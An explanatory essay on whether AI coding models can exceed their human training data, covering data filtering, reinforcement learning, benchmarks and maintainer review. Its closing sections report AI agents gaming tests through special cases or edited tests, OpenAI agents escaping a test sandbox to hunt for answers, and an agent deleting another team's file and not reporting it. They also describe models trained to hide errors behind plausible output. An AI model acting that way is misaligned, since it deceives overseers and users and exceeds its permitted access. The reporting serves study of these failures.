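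Under the same equation, a poor rewriter could make the collection worse. One that fixed 10% of faults and added new ones to 1% of functions would push the share up toward 10%. In a sample of 100,000 files, Fujii and colleagues found syntax errors in 0.73% after the first rewrite and 0.46% after the second, so these errors did not build up. This is limited evidence, because there were only two passes and syntax errors are the easiest kind to notice.

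Averages also hide faults that every rewriter misses. If every model in the chain misses a bug that mishandles names with apostrophes, f is zero for that fault and it remains after every round.

### How much AI progress comes from better data

A researcher argues in Epoch AI's newsletter (2026) that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The researcher's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

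The argument for data draws on the work of Beren Millidge. AI companies used to train on largely unprocessed web pages, but now use carefully processed, often machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on it. Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of over a billion dollars. Training a model on another model's output can also save a lot of compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute.

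This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since high spending doesn't show how much the data helped. The DistilBERT figure also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A company that wants to build the world's best model can't avoid using that compute, because there is no better model to learn from. And some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

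The essay's second explanation is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times more efficient than an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, close to the largest runs in the study's data, all the improvements together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000. But this estimate extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

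The essay's author thinks both explanations are partly right. The better-data explanation more closely fits the observation that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. Patel and Han's experiments also support it.

Davidson agrees that algorithms needing ever larger training runs make a software intelligence explosion less likely, but gains from better data might continue with a fixed stock of chips. The essay's author suggests that better practice environments for reinforcement learning might even be enough for an explosion, but overall now thinks one is less likely than before, because limited compute will probably hold it back.

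If the argument about data is even partly right, it weakens the claim that models learn from a fixed stock of mediocre code. The data would have been improving quickly for years, and this would be one of the main reasons models got better.

### What selection can lose

A model that selects training data passes its biases on to the next model. When ByteDance had a model score web pages about code, it gave online shops and documentation sites high scores because their layout was tidy. It gave forums low scores, although *Seed-Coder* describes much of their content as valuable. Excluding forums would also remove some of the most useful criticism of poor code. ByteDance corrected for this by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of site. It isn't clear that an automated loop would have made the same correction.

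Using a different model to judge the code may not help. ByteDance compared three models' scores for code files and found that they largely agreed. This could mean that all three recognized good code, or that they had learned the same preferences.

Strict selection can also remove rare knowledge. The phi-1 filter rated a file from a text editor plugin as having low educational value. A beginner would learn little from that file, but a model trained without such files will struggle to write a plugin. Gunasekar and colleagues report that phi-1 was weak on uncommon packages and specific programming interfaces. It also did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes, which they attribute partly to the uniform style of its training data.

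Filtering also leaves less code to train on. The phi-1 filter kept about a sixth of the code, and the model trained on its small collection roughly eight times. That worked well for a small model. But if a company with enough compute to train once on every file in a large collection kept only the best sixth, it would have to train on each file six times to use the same compute, and the sixth pass presumably teaches the model less than the first. Strict filtering should therefore help most when compute is scarce and code is plentiful, and less at the companies with the most compute. This may be one reason ByteDance, which wanted trillions of tokens, dropped only the worst tenth.

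Rewriting avoids some of this loss because it can keep the knowledge in a badly written file, but it can take a lot of computing time. Fujii and colleagues' first rewrite took about 15 times as much as one of their training runs, although other developers can reuse the result. The model doing the rewriting can also make things up. When the Qwen team had a model turn web pages into Wikipedia-style articles, it sometimes invented references and web addresses. The team then restricted rewriting to changes that preserved the original content. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* also recommends using as little machine-written data as possible, because too much of it makes a model's answers less varied and the model harder to adapt to new tasks.

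### When unpolished code helps

Gupta and colleagues tested whether rewritten code makes the original unnecessary. They continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of raw code, rewritten code, or an equal mix of the two. They then tested each version on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 28.7% | 58.7% |
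| Rewritten code | 40.9% | 5.6% |
| Half of each | 30.5% | 60.3% |

The fall from 59% to 6% probably reflects a change in coding style rather than a loss of programming ability. Fujii and colleagues saw a smaller drop on MBPP, about 10 points, and traced it to function names. Some MBPP problems use unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. A model trained on tidy code changes this to `is_power_of_two`, and the test fails because it cannot find the function. Gupta and colleagues also blame the uniform style of the rewritten code.

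The result still matters in practice because a coding agent working on an existing project has to use the names already there, however ugly. The model evidently learned to do this from raw code, and mixing raw code back in restored the MBPP score. But the mixture lost most of the improvement on HumanEval, so neither kind of data was best for everything.

Faulty code can be useful too, if the model learns to repair it. The Qwen team had models insert bugs into working projects. The team kept a bug only if the project's existing tests then failed and undoing the change fixed the problem. This produced about 800,000 repair tasks in more than nine programming languages. The team also trained on repairs from real pull requests. In both cases, the model is given the faulty code and learns to produce the repair.

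## Learning from whether the code works

Selecting and rewriting code gives a model better examples, but the model still learns by imitating them. Running a program shows whether that particular program works, which is information no example contains. This feedback is the strongest reply to the ceiling claim.

If most programmers build the log-in function's database query in the unsafe way, a model that imitates them at a low temperature nearly always does too. But if tests score the code, and they include a user called O'Brien and an attacker who enters `alice' --` as the name, the unsafe version fails both tests. A version that passes scores higher even if hardly anybody writes it.

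### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a coding model writes eight programs for the same task, and two pass all the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the mean score is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

A common training method called GRPO turns each score into an "advantage". Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is

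Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each failing program gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

Training then changes the model's weights in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log p(programᵢ),

where ∇ log p(programᵢ) is the change in the weights that would most quickly make program i more likely. The two passing programs become more likely and the six failing ones less likely. Each step is small, and the model goes through thousands of tasks.

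The size of the push depends on how unusual a result is within its group.

| Programs that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A successful attempt gets the strongest encouragement when the other seven fail. But if all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Cai and colleagues point out that this happens most often on the hardest problems, which are the ones a model would have to learn from to extend its abilities.

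The advantage also applies to every token of a program, so training reinforces a clumsy line in a passing program as much as the line that made it work. Pass/fail tests therefore don't directly reward a model for writing code that is easy to read or change.

### How a rare solution becomes a common one

Suppose a model finds the solution to a task only once in 100 tries on average. The chance that it turns up at least once in 500 tries is

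1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or 99.3%. A group of eight attempts contains it only 7.7% of the time, so the model may have to return to the task dozens of times. But when the solution does appear, it usually gets the +2.65 in the table, and the model becomes more likely to write it again. Once its probability reaches 5%, about a third of groups contain it, and at 20% more than four fifths do.

Voting and low temperatures, by contrast, suppress rare solutions such as a much faster algorithm that few programmers use. That algorithm would do best if the score included running time. *RLPF* (2026) argues that most reinforcement learning on code rewards only correct results, so it doesn't teach a model to prefer the faster of two correct programs. It proposes rewarding speed too.

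Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *AuXSpec*. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check proofs. A correct and fast program scored 1, and a correct but slow one scored 0.5. Slow programs made up 14.5% of the correct ones at first and 67.4% around the middle of training, but only 0.4% by the end. Early on, few attempts worked at all, so a slow solution scored above the average for its group of attempts, and training encouraged it. Once fast solutions became common, a score of 0.5 was below average, and training began to discourage slow ones. Another model judged which programs were slow, so the results don't rest purely on measured running times.

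Some solutions are too rare for this process. If a model finds one only once in a million tries, it has about a 0.05% chance of finding it in 500 tries. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this limit by training models to produce one particular film quote. When only the exact quote earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time showed no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it in the same setup.

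Rewarding partial progress can help. Suppose a program needs ten separate improvements, and the model finds each one once in 100 tries. It would find all ten together once in 10²⁰ tries. But if the score rises with each improvement, and the model keeps each one before looking for the next, it needs only about 1,000 tries on average.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behavior it almost never showed before. But the detailed reward in their quote experiment counted the edits needed to turn the model's text into the right answer, so the score gradually revealed that answer. Tests can give partial credit even if no one has written the right program. A program that passes six tests out of ten is often closer to working than one that passes two, although passing the remaining four may require a completely different approach.

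Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought of. A program verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification for every valid input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training with such a verifier raised a model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a set of problems in a language built for this kind of proof. The model also improved in a proof language that did not appear in its training, so what it learned seems not to be specific to one language.

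A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. When experts reviewed 300 specifications that models had written for *AuXSpec*, they found nine that reflected a misunderstanding of the problem that neither running the code nor proving the two halves of the specification equivalent had revealed.

### Tasks that a model sets for itself

Reinforcement learning uses up tasks. Developers started with programming problems and bug reports, most of them written by people, but a model can write its own tasks if a computer can check the answers.

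In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve problems. The model wrote a short Python program and an input, and a computer ran the program to get the output. The model then had to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fitted several examples. The computer could check all three kinds of answer by running code.

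The reward for setting a task was 1 minus the share of attempts that solved it, or zero if none did. A task that the model solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75. A task it solved every time earned nothing, so the tasks could get harder as the model improved.

After a coding model with 7 billion parameters was trained this way, without any tasks from people, its average score rose from 57% to 62% on three coding tests and from 24% to 39% on six mathematics tests. The model had already learned from a great deal of human code in pretraining, so "zero" describes only this later stage of training.

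Later in 2025, researchers at Meta applied the same idea to whole software projects with a method called Self-play SWE-RL. One copy of the model put a bug into a real project, along with tests that would expose it, and another copy tried to fix the bug. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It improved more than a model that trained on issues and tests from people.

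Human programmers still wrote the projects, but their code served as practice material rather than as a model of good work. A poorly written project can serve this purpose if its tests distinguish a broken version from a working one.

Neither method's reward measures whether a task is worth learning from. A model could earn a high reward for setting obscure puzzles that it sometimes solves but that teach it nothing useful. So Salvaggio's worry that a closed loop of AI systems will converge on the same tasks applies here, even though the answers can be checked.

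### Search guided by an evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for one very good program instead of changing a model's weights as reinforcement learning does. People supply a starting program and an evaluator that scores any program. Gemini models suggest changes, the evaluator runs each new version, and the system keeps the ones that score well as starting points for further changes. This is close to the calculation with ten improvements, because the system saves partial progress instead of starting again each time.

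One of its results is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so his method takes seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

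It also found a better rule for assigning work to the computers in Google's data centers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In both cases, the evaluator could detect an improvement that nobody had written down. The method only works on problems where people can write a good evaluator. They can write one for running speed, which Anthropic uses to score its models when they rewrite training code to run faster.

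A search can also work with a less complete check. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. These checks can quickly rule out a false idea, but passing them does not prove an idea true.

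### Whether training adds ability or only sharpens it

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model happens to try. Some researchers therefore argue that it only makes the model's existing good answers more frequent and doesn't teach the model anything new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get hundreds of attempts.

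Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but worse with many. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for code, including for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models solved.

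A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 80 of them 60% of the time and never solves the other 20. Its score with one attempt per problem rises from 5% to 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve practically all 100, while the trained model would solve only 80.

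The code results matter because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, whereas a model can guess a numerical answer in mathematics. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods don't take a model beyond what it could already do, but that learning from a stronger model's worked answers can. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

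Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined the evidence and found that much of it was weaker than it looked. Among nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one met the statistical standard for overtaking, and it no longer did after a correction for testing multiple models. The length limits also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit in 31% of its answers and its trained version in only 12%.

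Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition mathematics problems with a much higher limit. The original versions of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models overtook the trained versions at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

In each of the two smaller models, the loss came from 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the original model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. On most of these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. After training, each smaller model also solved about a dozen problems that its original never had.

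In theory, training need not remove any. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. In the simplest case of a formula that Yang gives, ideal training with such a penalty multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor:

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/λ) · p/(1 − p),

where p is the chance of success before training, q is the chance afterward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the factor is 100, a chance of 1% becomes 50%, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1%. A chance of exactly zero stays at zero. Real training is much less even. Yang gives the example of two problems that an original model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

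One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model for much longer and reported new abilities on visual puzzles where the original did badly, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). But ProRL's model was one of the two small ones that did worse than before training in Yang's test, so longer training doesn't reliably prevent losses on problems the original could already solve.

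Sun and colleagues replied more directly, using code. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into a new programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. They chose a family of problems that a model with 4 billion parameters failed to solve even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass/fail training failed because there were no successes to reinforce. Rewarding the model for each test it passed helped at first but soon stopped helping. They then switched this partly trained model back to pass/fail scoring. It solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, then abruptly learned to solve nearly all of them.

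The original model may have had a tiny chance of success, since failing 128 times per problem doesn't prove the chance was zero. But raising a chance that small to almost 100% is hard to distinguish from learning something new. A stronger limitation is that the test problems came from the same family as the training problems. In other experiments, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could often solve harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills, but still did poorly when a problem required a very different kind of solution.

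The *AuXSpec* experiment used a wider range of problems. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to write formal specifications, then trained a copy further using reinforcement learning with partial credit. Within 256 attempts, both versions solved the same 256 of the 300 test problems. Only the version with reinforcement learning solved another 33, and only the version without it solved one more. The version without it was still improving slowly at 256 attempts, so it might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts. Other models also helped score the attempts, so some of the new information came from them and not from running code.

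*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports gains on real software projects, including ones not used in training, whether the model gets one attempt or eight. Eight attempts are too few to rule out sharpening, but the result shows that the improvement is not limited to puzzles.

Cai and colleagues tried to get around groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a stronger model's worked answers to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the share of mathematics problems that models could solve in 256 attempts, while reinforcement learning alone did not. The method would not help a company whose model is already the best, because there would be no stronger model to provide the answers.

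The table shows how training changed the share of problems that models solved when they had several or many attempts.

| Experiment | Attempts | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, new programming language | 128 | +100 points |
| Wang and colleagues, formal specifications | 256 | +10.6 points |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, real software issues | 8 | +9.6 points |
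| Cai and colleagues, mathematics with some teacher help | 256 | +9.8 points |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics without it | 256 | −0.5 points |
| Yang, mathematics, two 7B models | 128 | +0.8 and −0.1 points |
| Yang, mathematics, two 1.5B models | 128 | About −2 points |

Training added most where the starting model was weak and the score rewarded partial progress, and little or nothing where the starting model could already solve most problems given enough attempts. The mathematics results are therefore poor evidence for a general limit on what training can add, but they show that pass/fail training can stop making progress.

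Sharpening alone would refute part of the ceiling claim. If a model that writes a good program once in 100 tries learns to write it half the time, it now writes better code than most of its examples. But a self-improvement loop would eventually run out of good answers to sharpen, so it also needs partial credit, new tasks or search to find answers the model could not reach before.

### Results that no person had produced

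The experiments on small models show how a model can surpass the examples it was trained on. The data ceiling would limit a model to techniques that already appear somewhere in its data. The most direct evidence against it is a new technique from a leading model, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents.

3-SAT is a basic problem in computer science: deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. People had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew exponentially with n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that this growth is unavoidable, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

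The new algorithm disproves the hypothesis. 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, which is not the algorithm's actual running time, 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. The algorithm can also count the settings that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof is also written in Lean, so a computer can check each step. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result at about the same time.

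The model could not have copied this algorithm, because no person had found one. It did build on human work, and the paper lists 92 references, so the model may have combined known methods in a new way. Anthropic doesn't say how much reinforcement learning contributed to the discovery. But the ceiling claim applies to any model that learns from human code, however its developers train it, and this model wrote an algorithm that goes beyond the human record. According to the paper's web page, people understand only "some parts" of the algorithm.

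An algorithm that is better in theory may not make better code in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹'⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. He did not analyze Anthropic's version. So this result shows that a model can discover something new about computation, but not that it can make ordinary programs faster.

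Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software within the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix such flaws. People had written and widely used this software without fixing these flaws.

Security flaws are well suited to learning from results because an attack either works or fails. The number of flaws the model found doesn't show how many it missed, or that any were of a new kind. It may have looked for familiar flaws in more code than people had time to examine. But a model that had simply absorbed programmers' blind spots would have been much less likely to find so many of their mistakes.

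This ability could also improve the code that later models learn from, if the model can repair the flaws it finds. Flaws that people overlooked would otherwise survive every rewrite. Anthropic says there were so many flaws that the main difficulty in cyber defense had shifted from finding them to patching them fast enough.

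## What tests miss: design, maintenance and cheating

A model trained by running its programs and scoring the results can move beyond the habits of the programmers it learned from, but this training teaches it only what affects the score. Two programs that behave the same way in the tests get the same score, however different their code is.

Two hypothetical online shops check passwords on 30 pages each. In the first, every page calls a single log-in function, while in the second, a coding agent has copied that function into each page. Both shops pass all their tests. A year later, the owners replace MD5 with a safer method, which takes one edit in the first shop and 30 in the second. If somebody overlooks a page, customers can no longer log in there. The agent's copying caused this problem, but the original test results would not have revealed it.

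### One theorem in 17 million lines or 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

The volunteers who develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Ordinary software tests provide far less certainty.

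But a proof can pass all these checks and still be almost impossible for a person to follow. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file contained comments and that compiling the whole proof took 21 hours on a powerful rented computer. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting everything the final theorems did not use. They could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needed, many of which Lean's library lacked.

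On November 25, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two if Mathlib is already in place. Rubinstein (2026) describes checks of both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The two versions prove identical theorems, and Lean accepted all 175,187 modules of the original and all 794 of the compact edition.

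If a proof checker supplied the score in reinforcement learning, both versions would get full marks, so training would not favor the shorter one. AI seems capable of writing the shorter version, since Claude helped to shorten the original within five days, but people had to decide that a shorter proof was worth the effort.

Rewarding short proofs would not fully solve the problem. Sernau and colleagues also made a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide to the argument. A score based on length would rank it below the compact edition, although most mathematicians would presumably learn more from it. Poor structure also does more harm in software than in mathematics, because programmers keep changing a useful program for years, while a correct proof can stay as it is.

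### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In early 2026, METR measured the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written repairs to three well-known Python projects. Most of the repairs had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each repair.

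The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for their strictness. If they approved 34% of a model's repairs, for example, the adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected repairs were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the bug, so the tests had missed errors as well as poor style.

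Newer models did better with the maintainers too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Approval seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The models, all now more than a year old, had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The original human repairs changed only about 17 lines on average, so the maintainers had little chance to judge larger questions of design.

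Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a good fix that works differently. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it examined.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to include maintainers' standards in the score. For the test described in its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what they would require before accepting a change. The score combines tests with a weighted list of criteria, and failing any criterion marked as a blocker reduces the score to zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the published score averages five attempts at each task, and that an attempt also gets zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

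If three of an agent's five attempts at a task fail a blocker and the other two earn 90% and 80% of the points, the average score for that task is 34%. The score is therefore not the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, requires better design and more thorough work than version 1.1. Its tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines. The table shows how scores fell.

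| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. It is hard to know how far this falls short of good human work. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written repairs that their projects had once accepted, so competent programmers might also score well below 100%.

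SWE-2, which had the largest drop, is Cognition's own model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning raised its score on version 1.1 by about 6 points over Kimi K3, the model it started from. That training could explain the drop if it improved the skills the older test measured more than the general ability to write acceptable code. But SWE-2 might simply be worse at large tasks.

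### When agents build on their own code

A single review can catch some bad structure, but other design problems appear only when somebody tries to extend the program. *SlopCodeBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues, tests for these by having agents repeatedly extend their own code to meet new requirements. In most runs, the code became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in a few overgrown functions. Human projects that the researchers tracked over time showed no comparable decline. Asking the agents for cleaner code improved their initial code but did not stop it from deteriorating.

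Poor structure may be one source of the worsening drag that could stop acceleration in the growth model. If it made each round of changes take 3% more work than the last, the work per round would double after about 24 rounds. However, messy code may hinder agents less than people. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, agents succeeded as often in messy projects as in clean ones and used only slightly more tokens. If someone asks them to or their training rewards it, agents can also reorganize a program when its structure becomes a problem, as Claude helped to do with the Riemann proof.

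### How a poor score can teach worse code

A poor scoring method can also teach a model bad habits that its human examples did not have. Jamie Twiss, who runs the analytics company Carrington Labs, made this argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. AI companies can train models on whether users accept suggested code, and users tend to accept code that runs. They may be satisfied for weeks with a program that hides a problem and produces a plausible wrong answer, but annoyed by one that reveals the problem by stopping with an error message.

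For example, suppose a user asks for a calculation that depends on missing data. Users accept code that reports the missing data 30% of the time, and code that makes up values without saying so 80% of the time. If a model writes both kinds equally often, the average acceptance rate is 55%. Code that makes up values scores 25 points above that average and code that reports the missing data scores 25 points below it, so training makes the model hide problems more often. The users' programming skill hardly matters here, because they judge the code before its faults appear.

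Twiss tested several versions of ChatGPT on a short program that failed because it referred to a column missing from the data. GPT-4 generally gave answers that would help a user find the problem. GPT-5 used the row numbers in place of the missing column, so the program ran without an error but produced meaningless results.

This is a real fault, but the test is weak evidence for his explanation. It involved one small task, and Twiss asked for finished code without commentary, which discouraged the models from giving the best response: telling the user that the column did not exist. We also can't tell from a model's answer how its developer trained it. Training on tests could have had the same effect if it gave a higher reward to a program that ran than to one that stopped with an error. The models he tested are also no longer the leading ones.

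### Cheating to get a better score

Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. An agent asked to fix the log-in function might write a special case for the name O'Brien, or change the test so it always passes. In both cases, other people with apostrophes in their names still cannot log in.

Reinforcement learning can make such cheating common, just as it can make a rare good solution common. If only one program in a group passes the tests, training reinforces it equally strongly whether it solves the problem with a new algorithm or cheats on the tests.

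Cheating on a test can cause harm beyond a wrong score. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte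 file that another team was still using and did not report doing so.

These models probably all learned from much of the same public code, yet the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. So bad human code alone probably doesn't explain the cheating, and developers appear to have considerable influence over it through later training. But the tracker counts only the cheating its graders notice, so a model that cheated more subtly would look more honest.

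Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds particular loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This makes measurement more reliable for those loopholes, but agents might still find others.

### The argument for a "Goodhart singularity"

Automated AI research would rely heavily on scores, so misleading scores could affect the whole self-improvement process. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that an isolated data center full of AI researchers would mostly get better at whatever it could measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

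Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practice. For most kinds of work, AI companies have plenty of text describing the work but few records of how people do it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people publish is the work itself. He argues that better learning algorithms would not help in the other cases, since a model cannot learn from data that doesn't exist.

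Reed also doubts that automated researchers could simulate the missing experience. To know whether a simulation had made a model better at running a company, they would need a way to judge success, and a benchmark would be only a rough substitute for real customers. Some of the information doesn't exist until people make choices in a market. He therefore expects AI to become generally superhuman through long and expensive use in the real world, not within months of automating AI research.

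The objection about bad human code plays little part in Reed's argument. He treats programming as the field with the best training data, and he accepts that AI might take over AI research completely. His argument is about whether faster AI research would lead to a singularity in the broad sense. It leaves open the narrower acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which is mostly limited to improving algorithms.

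Reed cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject nearly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests, and infers that a company can raise test scores without writing more acceptable code. METR's results do not fully support this inference, because maintainers also approved more repairs from newer models. The tests exaggerated the models' ability but still partly measured it.

Reed's claim about practice is also stronger than the evidence from training supports. Training a model on program proofs in one language also made it better at proofs in another, though running a company differs far more from writing proofs than one proof language does from another. Reed considers a related objection, that an AI could leave the data center with a learning algorithm so good that it would master new work almost immediately. He answers that its designers would need a wide range of real problems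 to develop and test such an algorithm.

Reed recognizes that AI companies can collect data from customers while automating their research, and he does not think superintelligence is impossible. But if he is right, the speed of progress would depend partly on how quickly customers adopted AI and shared the resulting data, and faster programming would not change that pace.

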